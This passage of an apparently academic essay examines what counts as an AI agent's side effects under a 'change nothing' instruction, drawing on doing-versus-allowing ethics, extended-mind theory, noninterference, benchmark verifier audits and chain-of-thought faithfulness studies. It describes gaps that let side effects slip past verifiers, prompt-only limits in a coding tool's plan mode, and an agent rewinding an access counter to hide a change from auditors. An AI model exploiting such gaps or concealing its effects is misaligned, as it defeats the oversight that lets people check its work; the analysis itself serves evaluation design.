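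The fact that Bob drove off is positive, but it matters to Victor's death only because of a negative fact, that the car was no longer in the way. (If the boulder had been too big for the car to stop, Bob's driving off would have made no difference.) So it too counts as background. Woollard makes an exception if the missing barrier belonged to the victim. The barrier's absence is then part of the sequence, because the victim has lost a protection of his own.

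In Woollard's sense, a thing belongs to people if it is theirs to use for now, even if they don't legally own it, so a car that Bob has borrowed from a neutral third party belongs to him. This suits computers well because, although an agent owns nothing, a firm can set aside a folder for its use. Belonging also differs from being a part, since Bob's car is not part of Bob. Whether a thing belongs to an agent may therefore be a better guide to what the agent is free to dispose of than whether it is part of the agent. But the firm is not a neutral third party, because it both lends the agent the folder and suffers if something goes wrong. Likewise, Bob's case would be much less clear if Victor had lent him the car.

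### Stopping a process

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, argues instead that removing a barrier counts as letting harm happen only if the remover provided the barrier, and it either needs something more from the remover or hasn't started to work yet. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building above a safety net that a firefighter has put up. On this account, an enemy who takes the net away kills the person, but the firefighter merely lets the person die by moving the net to another building where two people need it.

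Suppose the process that the accounts agent left running copies each day's ledger entries to a spare disk. The agent later stops the process, and that night the main disk fails. The agent had provided this protection itself, and it lasted only while the process ran, so the agent seems to have let the entries be lost, as the firefighter let the person die. If the agent had stopped the firm's own backup program instead, it would have done the damage, even though the two commands might differ only in the process number.

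This depends on treating a running process as aid still in progress, which is debatable, since the process needs no further action from the agent. McMahan allows that aid needing no further action can still be in progress if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". But the computer belongs to the firm, so the agent counts as the provider only if the firm has set aside some of the computer's processing time for the agent.

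McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing* that someone who withdraws aid merely lets the other person die, assuming that accepting the aid didn't deprive that person of other support. If the firm had switched off its own backups because the agent's copies made them unnecessary, stopping the process would be much worse than ending a favour. Woollard's discussion of guns adds another exception. In most guns, a catch holds back a spring until the shooter pulls the trigger. The catch belongs to the shooter, but it helps to create the danger, so releasing it is doing harm. Similarly, if an agent has queued a thousand emails behind a process of its own and then stops that process, it can't claim that it only removed a barrier.

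Leaving a process running can also be the wrong choice. McMahan discusses a man who accidentally knocks someone into the water and then fails to rescue him. Failing to rescue him is only letting him drown, but it makes the earlier knock a killing. Suppose the accounts agent notices that its process is filling the firm's disk. If it takes the null action, the process keeps running, and starting that process becomes the act that filled the disk. Doing nothing afterwards doesn't free an agent from responsibility for what it started.

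Persson and Savulescu (2005) reject McMahan's account in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*. They argue that when people let something happen, things turn out as they would have if those people had made no decision at all. Withdrawing aid makes a change, so it causes the outcome, no matter who provided the aid. They suspect McMahan of calling some withdrawals "letting die" because they are permissible, since people may surely use resources that properly belong to them. They also point out an odd result. On McMahan's view, someone who removes fish he has bred from his own aquarium lets them die, but if a fish from the sea has slipped in among them, he kills that one and lets the others die.

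This dispute may be partly about words. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, argues that killing and causing death can each be understood in two ways, and that one of these protects the usual view that a doctor who withdraws treatment lets the patient die. But Persson and Savulescu's account is a better fit for an instruction to change nothing. The firm asked for no changes, and the agent made a change by stopping a process, whoever started it. Whose process it was affects how serious the change is and whether the agent was entitled to make it.

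### Deleting notes that others use

Suppose the bookkeeper finds the agent's note that the firm enters refunds as negative sales, starts to rely on it, and throws away her own list of such rules. The agent later deletes the note while tidying its folder, and the next month she enters the refunds wrongly. If the note was part of the agent, deleting it was a kind of forgetting, and the exemption covers it. But the deletion is partly why the firm's ledger now contains wrong entries.

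Deleting the note returned the folder to how it would have been if the agent had never acted, but it did not give the bookkeeper back the list she would still have had.

Unlike the copying process, a saved note stays on the disk without further work from the agent, and this one was already in use. By McMahan's conditions, the agent has therefore done the harm and not merely allowed it. Woollard's account may give a different answer. She considers someone whose bank account pays its interest to a poor village every month. The villagers have fed themselves on this money for over a year when the owner removes it. She says the owner merely allows the harm, because the money was never the villagers', but may have to give them notice if they have come to rely on it. On this view, the bookkeeper's reliance on the note doesn't make it hers. It would count as hers if the firm had provided the notes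 for its staff to use, because Woollard treats a resource that a third party intends for the victim as the victim's own.

| What the agent does | McMahan | Woollard | Persson and Savulescu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops its own copying process | Lets the loss happen | Lets it happen | Causes it |
| Stops the firm's backup program | Does the harm | Does the harm | Causes it |
| Deletes its own note, which the bookkeeper happened to use | Does the harm | Lets it happen, but may owe notice | Causes it |
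| Deletes a note that the firm meant its staff to use | Does the harm | Does the harm | Causes it |

The entries for the agent's own process and note assume that the firm has set aside the necessary resources for the agent's use. They don't depend on whether the process or the note is part of the agent. Even under the most lenient answer about the note, the agent has to warn the people who use it before deleting it. That could be difficult, because an agent often can't tell who has read its files.

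### Damage to an extended mind

Membership does have moral consequences when somebody else damages the part. Chalmers, as quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*, says that if the extended mind hypothesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft. Carter and Palermos (2016), in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, develop an argument for this:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for the person's mental faculties is personal assault.
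2. A device can be such a part if it is suitably integrated with the person.
3. Intentionally compromising such a device is therefore, plausibly, personal assault.

They support the first premise with an English legal ruling that bodily injury may include injury to the parts of the body responsible for someone's "mental and other faculties". The second premise depends on extended cognition, which they don't try to prove. Their test for integration is stricter in some ways than the trust and glue criteria, because the person and the device must continuously affect each other. A shopping list fails this test because it affects the shopper but the shopper doesn't keep affecting it. Otto's notebook passes only if he is constantly reading it and writing in it.

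Carter and Palermos illustrate the test with two people whose laptops a hacker disables. One laptop is new. The owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he thinks. On their view, only the second owner has been assaulted. They also discuss Neil Harbisson, an artist born able to see only in black and white, who hears colours through a device attached to his skull. In 2012, police tried to pull it off his head. If they had damaged it so that it scrambled his colours, Carter and Palermos argue, treating this as damage to property would be a prejudice in favour of biology.

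One objection to treating damage to a laptop as assault is that the laptop is easy to replace and its contents are easy to restore. Defenders of extended assault reply that, by the same reasoning, an attack that cost someone a natural limb would count only as property damage once bionic limbs worked just as well. Ruiz Rivera (2026) makes a stronger objection in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*. He argues that, ethically, extended assault is either just a new name for the same wrong or rests on the mistaken idea that the right against assault gives stronger protection than the right against property damage. This seems right, since most people would rather be slapped than have their house burned down, even though the slap is an assault and the fire is property damage.

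Even if Carter and Palermos are right, their argument covers only what other people may do to the device. The owner of the older laptop can wipe it himself without assaulting anyone. But if the laptop infects his colleagues' computers, they have the same complaint whether or not it is part of his mind.

The bookkeeper's case is harder, because she might pass their test too. Suppose she reads, corrects and rearranges the agent's notes all day, and they in turn guide her work. The notes could then be part of her mind, and the test allows them to be part of the agent as well. If the agent deleted one, it would alter itself and damage her memory in the same act. The developer can't excuse the deletion by saying that the note was part of the agent, because the same reasoning makes it part of the bookkeeper. And if Ruiz Rivera is right, the bookkeeper can object simply because she needed the note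 and the agent deleted it, without claiming it as part of herself.

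## Deciding by who can observe the change

The bookkeeper's complaint about the deleted note suggests judging every disputed change by who could tell that the agent had made it. A change would then count as an external effect if and only if somebody could ever detect it, whether it happened inside or outside the agent. Computer scientists worked out exact versions of this idea for keeping secrets and checking programs long before language model agents existed, so applying it to the accounts job is again an inference.

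### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a condition called noninterference for shared computers. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if, whatever commands anyone gives, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen with the first group's commands removed. If people without security clearance see the same thing whether or not people with clearance are using the computer, they have not learned any secrets through it.

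Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states the condition for a machine that moves from one state to the next as users act on it. Let α be any sequence of actions by anyone, and let a be an action that the observer v takes afterwards. Then test(α, a) is the output that v gets back, and purge(α, v) is the same sequence without the actions of anyone who must not interfere with v. The system is secure for v if

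test(α, a) = test(purge(α, v), a)

for every α and every a. Rushby compares a to an experiment by which the observer tries to learn what happened earlier. In the accounts job the observer might be the bookkeeper, and the actions to remove are the agent's. Opening the ledger is one experiment, and it should show her the same figures either way. Saving a file is another, and it would give the agent away if the agent's notes had filled the disk.

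Noninterference resembles the inaction baseline in that both remove the agent's actions, but the baseline compares states of the world, while noninterference compares only what an observer gets back. Noninterference also covers every possible sequence of actions, not just the one that occurred. An auditor can therefore refute it with a single pair of runs but can't prove it with any number of them.

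Rushby prefers noninterference to lists of permissions because a system can comply fully with such a list and still be obviously insecure. Likewise, an agent without permission to write to the accounts folder can still stop the bookkeeper from working by filling the disk.

The condition can be too strict. Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* give an example from cryptography. One user writes a message, the computer scrambles it with another user's random digits, and a third user sees the result. The third user learns nothing, because the result looks random whether or not there was a message. But the result differs from what would have appeared without the message, so under this condition the writer has interfered. Similarly, an agent that takes one number from a shared random number generator changes every number that other people get afterwards, though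 hardly any firm would mind. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty avoids this problem by comparing probabilities instead of exact outputs.

Strict noninterference would also forbid the agent's report, since the user sees it. Rushby mainly studies a kind of policy that can allow the report, in which one party may influence another only through an approved intermediary. In his example, the text of a message may reach the network only through an encryption unit, so an action on the unprotected side may affect the network only if the unit acts in between. The firm could set a similar rule that the agent may affect the ledger only through the bookkeeper. The rule would allow her to correct an entry after reading the report, but the agent would break it by causing the entry to change without any action of hers.

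### Observational purity

Programmers often put checks into their programs, for instance that an account's balance equals the sum of its entries. A check should leave the program running as it would have run without the check. Barnett, Naumann and colleagues (2006), in *Allowing State Changes in Specifications*, write this requirement as

assert Q ≅ skip

Here "assert Q" runs the check Q, "skip" is the command that does nothing, and ≅ means that replacing one with the other doesn't affect the rest of the program. The equivalence is a do-nothing constraint on a piece of code, with skip as the null action.

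The simplest way to ensure that a check changes nothing is to forbid it to write anything, but many useful functions do write. Some keep a cache of earlier results to avoid recalculating them. Barnett and colleagues therefore call a function observationally pure if its callers can't observe its side effects. Their examples include a function with a private cache and one that writes to a log file that the rest of the program never reads.

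Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam (2019), in *Checking Observational Purity of Procedures*, give an example that is small enough to follow by hand. A function calculates factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and stores the last number someone asked about together with the answer. The first request for 5! leaves 5 and 120 in the cache. The next request for 5! gets 120 from the cache without any multiplication. The function has changed its stored values, but the caller gets 120 both times, just as from a function that stores nothing. By their definition, a function is observationally pure if it always returns the same answer for the same input. (That is more than a do-nothing constraint needs. An agent that reads the ledger on two days may give two different answers without having changed anything.)

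Arora and colleagues assume that no other code can alter the cache and that no two calls overlap. Suppose calls can overlap, the cache holds 5 and 120, and one user asks for 6!. The function calculates 6 × 120, stores 720 in place of the 120, and then replaces the 5 with a 6. If another user asks for 5! between those two replacements, the function finds the 5 in its cache and returns 720 instead of 120.

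Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler rule, weak purity, under which a function may create new objects but must not change existing ones. This rule would allow the accounts agent's plan file, which is new, but not the change to the access counter, which already existed. However, the argument that weak purity is harmless relies on garbage collection, the automatic disposal of objects that a program no longer uses. Ordinary disks have no garbage collector, so the plan file stays until somebody deletes it, and the firm's backup program copies it every night.

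Observational purity is also easy to break from outside the function. Barnett and colleagues add a second function to their example, "leak", that returns the number of entries in the cache. The original function hasn't changed, but callers can now find out whether anyone has used it, so it is no longer observationally pure. Naumann, in *Observational Purity and Encapsulation*, concludes that observational purity is a property of a whole module, because the other functions must neither interfere with the cache nor expose it. A storage report that lists the size of every folder on the office computer exposes an agent's notes in the same way, so a developer can't promise that the notes are unobservable without knowing what other software the firm runs.

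Bao and Rompf (2025) conclude in *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems* that what is "external or internal" always depends on what one can observe. Applied to an agent, this means the boundary depends on who is observing, whereas the philosophers of the extended mind looked for a single boundary around the thinker.

### A cache with one reader and with two

Suppose the accounts agent also needs today's exchange rates. It keeps each rate for an hour after fetching it, so that the firm doesn't pay for the same rate twice. At 9:00 it fetches the price of a euro in dollars, which is 1.10. By 9:30, when the bookkeeper asks for the price too, it has risen to 1.12.

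| | Without the agent's query | Agent's cache is private | Agent and bookkeeper share the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the bookkeeper gets | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Time she waits | 300 ms | 300 ms | 2 ms |
| Does the cache pass? | | Yes | No |

In Rushby's notation, α is the agent's query at 9:00 and a is the bookkeeper's at 9:30. With the shared cache, the bookkeeper gets 1.10, which is test(α, a). Without the agent's query, the bookkeeper would get 1.12, which is test(purge(α, v), a). The two results differ, so the agent has interfered. The agent wrote the same entry to the shared cache as to the unshared one, and the only difference is that a second person reads the shared cache.

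If she had asked for a historical rate, which doesn't change, she would have got the same correct answer with or without the shared cache, but 298 milliseconds sooner with it. Strictly, that difference is still interference. Barnett and colleagues choose to ignore memory and power use, as well as the fact that timing can reveal garbage collection. A firm could ignore 298 milliseconds for similar reasons. It might decide otherwise if she could infer from a suspiciously fast reply that a colleague had looked up the Turkish lira the day before a confidential deal.

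### Who is on the list, and for how long

The private cache passes for the bookkeeper, but other people could still find traces of the job.

| Trace | Bookkeeper | System administrator | Whoever pays the bills | Rate service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan file | No | Yes | No | No |
| Memory note | Only through what later sessions do | Yes | No | No |
| Access counter | Yes, if she looks it up | Yes | No | No |
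| Charge for the query | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the list includes the administrator, even writing the plan file is forbidden, because an administrator can see every file on the computer. Listing everyone who could look would therefore forbid almost all writing. It seems better to list the people the instruction is meant to protect, which in the accounts job means those who work with the accounts or pay for the computer. Choosing them requires a judgement about people's interests, which the firm is better placed to make than a judgement about where a mind ends.

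The verdict also depends on when the observer looks. The shared cache drops each rate after an hour, so an observer who checks at 11:00 finds nothing wrong, although the bookkeeper may already have sent an invoice at the old rate. A private cache that grows every day passes for months, then fails on the day it fills the disk. Noninterference has no time limit, since Rushby defines it over all "subsequent outputs", but an auditor can check only for a limited time.

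It is hardest to decide whether the agent's own later sessions belong on the list. If they are on it, saving any useful memory fails the test, because a note is useful only if a later session acts differently after reading it. If they are off it, the note about refunds can still fail, because the bookkeeper is on the list. Suppose that next month she asks a new session to enter some refunds, and it enters them as negative sales because of the note. If it would have entered them differently without the note, then writing the note changed the ledger she sees and so affected her.

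Later sessions therefore don't need a place on the list, because their effects reach people who are already on it. Nobody has to decide whether a later session is the same agent as the one that wrote the note. But the auditor has to remove only the first job's actions and keep the later session as part of how the computer responds to the bookkeeper. Removing everything the agent ever does would mix the note's effects with the effects of work she asked for.

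### Frame conditions and stored state

People who test agents can't question every possible observer, so they usually compare stored data before and after a task. A task's specification has a postcondition, which describes what must be true when the task is finished, and a frame condition, which describes what must stay unchanged. For an agent told to change nothing, the frame condition is nearly the whole specification. It is also the harder part to write, because the list of things that should stay unchanged has no natural end. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969.

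Comparing whole databases avoids the need to list everything. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents on copies of business software and applies a closed-world rule, which counts any change beyond the expected ones as a side effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) makes a similar comparison while the agent is working. Somebody approves a list of lasting changes in advance, including how many times each may occur, and a program compares the list with what happened. The agent supplies neither the list nor the evidence, because it would then be vouching for itself. Each system that holds the data must also declare an "observation boundary", the objects and channels in which it can establish that a change occurred.

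That declaration is useful because a state comparison can itself observe only some changes. It can detect a changed row that no employee would ever open, but it misses an afternoon when the system ran slowly, or a wrong exchange rate that is no longer in the cache.

### The AppWorld and WorkArena audit

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined how well two benchmarks check their frame conditions. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for payments, music and messages, and WorkArena sets tasks in ServiceNow, a web platform for office work. Both grade agents with programs called verifiers.

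Abrich introduced one error by hand into each benchmark's own correct solution. A separate program inspected the resulting data before the verifier graded the run. Abrich counted a pass as the verifier's mistake only if this inspection had confirmed the error.

For AppWorld, Abrich tested the frame condition by editing runs to repeat the last action that wrote data. The test covered 48 tasks, three versions of each of 16 templates. In 33 tasks the repeat added no further write, just as liking a song twice has the same effect as liking it once. In the other 15 it did, and the verifiers rejected nine of those runs and passed six. Three of the six came from a task in which the agent asks coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. In the edited run, one coworker gets the same request twice, with an extra notification. The tests match new requests to the expected shares by recipient, so they miss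 the duplicate, though the coworker would have noticed it. In the other three, the agent added the same song to a queue twice, and the tests compared the queues without counting repeats.

In WorkArena, the edit filled in a form field that the task hadn't mentioned. Abrich scheduled 84 pairs, each with one edited run and one correct run, and 36 pairs produced usable results. The verifier, which was called once after the form was submitted, passed all 36 edited runs.

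WorkArena checks for this with a script in the web page that sets a flag when an agent changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag is usually gone by the time the verifier runs. Abrich then ran the verifier after every field. It caught all 12 runs that filled the extra field first. When the extra field was filled last, it caught all four runs where that field was a drop-down menu but missed all eight where it was a text field or a field linking to another record. Those two kinds of field register a change only when the user leaves them, which in these runs probably happened with the click that submitted the form. The bookkeeper's expired exchange rate is a slower version of the same problem, because the evidence is gone before anyone checks.

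Both gaps have simple fixes. For AppWorld, Abrich added one test per template that counts the new records. These tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. For WorkArena, a copy of the verifier that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

The verifiers did much better at checking postconditions. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the nine they passed were harmless. But Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked. The 36 WorkArena pairs also cover only 12 fields on two kinds of form. The audit shows that the gaps exist, but not how often agents' errors go undetected because of them. Abrich cites a study by S. Sun that found a similar pattern. The official checks of three benchmarks rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes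 to the final data, and all ten they missed were outside the task.

Agents sometimes repeat requests without anyone planting the error. AppWorld's published results include 249 runs that created a payment request. In 29 of these, the agent made the same call twice, though only six ended with two identical requests in the database, and all 29 failed the task as a whole. The gap also matters for training, because developers use such verifiers to reward models. Abrich found three published training methods that would give the duplicate dinner request the same full reward as the correct run, so training would not discourage the duplicate.

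### Fields that the checks ignore

Two runs of the same correct solution rarely leave identical data, because the computer stamps each record with the time and gives it a new identifier. A comparison that included these fields would reject nearly every correct run. Abrich therefore declares a set N of fields "with no task meaning", such as ids, timestamps, automatic numbers and display aliases, and defines a run's effect as the differences that remain when those fields are ignored. Leaving in a field that varies can ruin a comparison, and Abrich had to set aside 27 of the WorkArena pairs because the benchmark gave each copy of a task a new serial number.

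Putting a field in N is a decision about where to draw a boundary, much like Armstrong and Levinstein's choice of variables when they coarse-grain the world. The agent may then change that field freely, just as if the field were part of the agent. Whether this is harmless depends on who reads the field.

Suppose the accounts agent opens the ledger and saves it again without altering a figure. Only the modification time changes, so a check that ignores timestamps passes, but the bookkeeper may sort her files by date to see what she worked on last. Or suppose the agent creates a trial invoice and then deletes it. If the system numbers invoices automatically, the next real one is number 1042 instead of 1041, and a tax inspector may ask what happened to 1041. Even the access counter, which looks like an obvious candidate for N, would matter if the firm used it to find and throw away every invoice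 that nobody had opened for five years.

A better rule would be to ignore a field only if nobody on the list of observers relies on it. A firm can apply this rule, but benchmark designers can't easily do so, because the people in a simulated office don't rely on anything.

Abrich tried the repaired AppWorld tests on 13 earlier runs by real agents, all of which the original tests had passed. In one run, the agent had queued the right songs and then started playing them, which nobody had asked for, and the repaired tests passed that run too. Comparing the entire state would catch the unrequested playback. But many tasks have several acceptable results, and a verifier that accepts only one of them would fail agents that produced another.

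### Changes that nobody has noticed yet

One objection is that a change can matter before anyone can see it. A script that will run next month, a misleading note in memory and a slowly growing cache may all be invisible on the day the agent reports. Bao and Rompf distinguish a function's purity from its "ability". A function may cause no effects itself and still return something that can cause effects elsewhere, much like an agent that leaves behind a script it never ran.

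The reply is that noninterference covers everything the observer will ever see. If the script eventually changes the bookkeeper's ledger, she can see the change, so leaving the script there interferes with her from the start.

Rushby gives a way to check this one step at a time, based on a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer. For each observer, one groups together the states of the machine that look alike. The system is then secure under three conditions:

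1. States that look alike give the observer the same outputs.
2. An action by someone who must not interfere leaves the state looking as it did before.
3. States that look alike still look alike after any further action.

The last condition deals with delayed effects. Suppose the agent writes a file that reduces the free space on the disk from 10 megabytes to 2. The bookkeeper sees no difference while she reads the ledger, but when she later tries to save a 5-megabyte file, she fails where she would have succeeded before. The states before and after the agent's write therefore belong in different groups, and the free space has to count as part of what she sees, even if she has never looked at it. The agent then breaks the second condition as soon as it writes the file.

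This answers the objection in principle, but it requires a model of everything that could happen on the computer, which no firm has. A cautious substitute is to count a change as observable if it will last and anything outside the job might read it. That rule forbids some harmless changes, such as saving a small note that nobody will ever open.

The reply also fails to protect anyone missing from the list. If the agent copies the payroll into its private folder, the bookkeeper may never notice, but a thief who breaks into the computer has another place to find everyone's salary. To catch this, the firm has to list people it doesn't want looking, which returns noninterference to its original purpose of keeping secrets.

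An agent that winds the access counter back after a search improves its score under the inaction baseline, but this doesn't help it satisfy noninterference. Noninterference covers every sequence of actions, including one in which the bookkeeper checks the counter before the agent winds it back and sees 13 instead of 12. An auditor who compared only the final states would miss this difference.

The auditor needs a different rule from everyone else on the list because an auditor must be able to see what the agent did. The firm should explicitly allow the transcript and forbid the agent from editing it.

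## Scratchpads and memories

Judging a change by who can observe it requires knowing who reads each of the agent's notes and for how long. The accounts agent works with four bodies of text: its own reasoning, a plan file, a memory folder and the firm's archive of old invoices. Here is roughly how well each meets the trust and glue criteria.

| | Reasoning in the context | Plan file | Memory note | Invoice archive |
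|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Present at every step until compaction | Available throughout the job | Loaded at the start of later sessions | Available, but useful only for some accounts |
| Easy access | Nothing to fetch | One tool call | Nothing to fetch once loaded | One search |
| Automatic endorsement | Usually | Usually | Depends on the scaffold | Usually |
| Past endorsement | The model wrote it | The agent wrote it, though a user may edit it | An earlier session wrote it | No, other people wrote it |

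The archive meets Clark and Chalmers's criteria nearly as well as the agent's reasoning does. It plainly fails only past endorsement, the criterion they themselves doubted. Yet nobody would let the agent rewrite the firm's invoices on that basis. The four differ much more in how long they last and who else uses them than in how well they meet the criteria.

### Reasoning in the context

Many models write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces one token at a time and takes everything in its context as input for the next, so it reads its earlier reasoning without having to fetch it.

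If the text in an agent's scratchpad is part of its thinking, changing the text should change the answer. This is one half of the mutual manipulability test. The other half is trivially true, because doing the task produces the text. Researchers have run experiments on the first half since at least 2023, when Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted models' written reasoning. These researchers mostly want to know whether people can supervise a model by reading what it writes, so using their results to decide what counts as part of an agent is an inference.

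In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, puzzles that required it to follow a chain of two to six made-up facts and write down each step. They changed one written step to name something else, then let the model continue. The model reached the answer implied by the changed step in 88.2% of cases.

The model might only have been staying consistent with the text in front of it. To test this, the researchers also kept the text unchanged and replaced the numbers the model had computed at that step with numbers from a run in which the step was different. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the numbers in a random place. An even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its written steps, and its rate fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones.

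For the stronger model, this looks like good evidence that the written steps are part of the thinking. But when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed a fact in the question instead, the model gave the predicted answer in 83% of cases, so a fact it had merely been given affected the answer at least as much as a step it had written itself. The accounts agent would presumably behave the same way, since changing a figure in the ledger would change its report as surely as changing its reasoning. The experiment measures how much a piece of text affects the answer, and the firm's documents affect it a great deal.

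Some of what a model writes affects its decisions less than it appears to. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a checklist, a query or a similar structure, then give a decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. In one task, the models graded chemistry answers by adding up the items on a marking scheme. The researchers then edited the structure and asked for the decision again. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the decision matched the structure was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower when it had to match both before and after the edit than when it only had to match before.

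The largest model Somov and colleagues tested, Qwen3-235B, did worst when it had to trace the steps of a short computer program. Its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time, but matched the trace both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the result directly from the program, without using the trace. Somov and colleagues conclude that such structures work as "influential context" and are not a reliable basis for the decision. The models they tested are fairly old now, and they switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning.

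Models also keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the internal numbers of nine models to estimate, at each step, whether the model had already committed to its final answer. In 58% of the steps where this estimate didn't match the progress of the written reasoning, the internal answer had already stabilised but the model was still writing as if undecided. Replacing this text hardly changed accuracy, and cutting the reasoning off there gave better results than cutting it off at a random point.

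By the standard of these experiments, the sentences in a chain of thought that come before the model reaches a decision would count as part of the agent, but many of those after it would not, and no firm could apply such a rule.

An unchanged answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may read a bad step and reject it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct reasoning from nine models and altered it in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Most of the models still reached the right answer nearly every time, often after writing something like "Wait", but the Wikipedia paragraph made every model's reasoning at least 50% longer on average. The most harmful change was a paraphrase that kept the meaning but removed most of the expressions of doubt.

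*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this reading. It describes a test in which researchers hid the question, so that a model had only the corrupted reasoning to work from. Some models, especially larger ones, still gave the right answer, so they can't have ignored the text and started again.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, partly avoid the problem by checking the later reasoning as well as the answer. They inserted flawed arguments into the reasoning of 12 open models and counted a change in either the later reasoning or the answer as a sign of influence. They also required the reasoning and the answer to agree, unless the output explained the change. The models failed this combined standard in 49.7% of cases, mostly because of unexplained disagreements rather than because the inserted argument had no effect.

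The experiments bear more on endorsement. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) showed four open models pieces of reasoning, half of them altered, and asked which ones had been altered. The models did only slightly better than chance. On two of the three sets of questions, they usually couldn't tell even when the whole second half of the reasoning was missing. They were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. Without a warning that someone might have altered the text, they did no better than guessing. An informal study by Cywiński and colleagues in 2025 had already found that two models rarely noticed such edits.

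These models seem to check whether a step is right, at least sometimes, without noticing who wrote it. That is an odd result for the trust and glue criteria. Otto would probably recognise a stranger's handwriting in his notebook, but past endorsement makes no visible difference to a model, and only the scaffold's log can show whether the model wrote a given line. (Napa and colleagues could not test the strongest commercial models, whose makers don't let outsiders edit the reasoning.)

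So the experiments don't settle whether the reasoning in item 1 is part of the agent, but there are simpler reasons to exempt it. Nobody else works from the agent's context, which ends with the job, and an agent that couldn't reason couldn't check the accounts. These reasons apply to the idle sentences as well as the useful ones.

The transcript is different because it stays on the disk and contains a copy of whatever the agent read. The firm should allow it for the auditor's sake, but keep it where only people who may see the accounts can open it. If the model adds up the March figures wrongly and reports an error that isn't there, the mistake is the agent's, whether or not the faulty line counts as part of the agent.

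### The plan file

Claude Code's plan mode is a rare example of a product that forbids changes but makes an exception for the agent's own notes. The programmer Armin Ronacher, who examined the mode in late 2025, explains in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) that the plan is an ordinary text file in one of Claude Code's own folders. The instructions told the model to make no changes to the system and described the plan as "the only file you can edit".

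Ronacher had expected the scaffold to remove the tools for changing files, but they were still there, and the model apparently used the normal editing tool to write its plan. Apart from the prompt's instructions, which the scaffold repeated from time to time, he found nothing that stopped the agent from changing files other than its plan file.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes stricter rules. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. During planning, either a second model reviews shell commands or the user has to approve any command that isn't on a built-in read-only list. These protections don't apply in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass all permission checks.

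It is hard to say how much has changed. Ronacher normally runs Claude Code with every permission switched on, so he may have seen something close to the case the documentation still excludes. He also read the implementation, whereas the documentation describes how the product is supposed to behave. Even now, plan mode isn't strictly read-only, because it permits any command the reviewing model approves. A test that leaves a few temporary files behind might well run.

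The exception for the plan file makes sense while the agent is still planning, whether or not the plan counts as part of the agent. Writing the plan leaves the user's project unchanged. The user has also asked to see the plan, so it is more like the report in the accounts job than a private note, and the user can change or reject it.

Once the user accepts the plan, however, Claude Code leaves plan mode and starts editing, in some cases without asking about each edit. Ronacher found that the scaffold then reads the plan back from disk and the agent works from it. An optional setting lets the user clear the rest of the planning conversation on approval, so that the plan holds most of what the agent learned.

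Suppose the plan contains the line "merge duplicate customer records". During planning, writing that line changes only a text file. After the user approves the plan, the agent follows the line and merges the records. The merge is an external effect caused by the agent, and it is acceptable only because the user read the line and agreed to it.

Once the user approves the plan, the plan file needs more protection than before, because it is now partly a record of the user's decision. If the agent could add "and delete the originals" after approval, it would be giving itself a permission that the user never gave. An exemption that reasonably let the agent edit the draft should therefore end at approval, even though the file is the same.

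Anthropic lets the user edit the plan before the agent proceeds, but Somov and colleagues found that models don't reliably follow an edited checklist. The models were worse at taking up a correction than at picking up a new error. Most of the problem went away when the researchers gave them a tool that worked out the decision from the checklist. Newer models may well do better with a plain-language plan. Still, if it matters that the agent skips a step, it is safer to have the scaffold block the step than to cross it out.

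The plan file in item 2 only lists which accounts the agent has checked and which remain. If the firm has set aside a folder for the agent, it has implicitly allowed this kind of use, and the file does no harm as long as it stays small and nobody else relies on it. If we draw the agent's boundary narrowly, the file is still an external effect, but one the firm has permitted.

If the firm has not set aside a folder, the agent could keep the list in its replies instead. Khan and Lipizzi tried this in their trip-planning experiment by telling the models to repeat every requirement at the end of each reply. All four models recalled all five requirements in every run. This also worked in a version with 25 turns, though by then it cost 23% to 58% more than having no memory.

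An agent can therefore do a short job without a plan file, but the firm gains little by forbidding one. If the scaffold saves a transcript, the plan still ends up on the same disk, in many copies.

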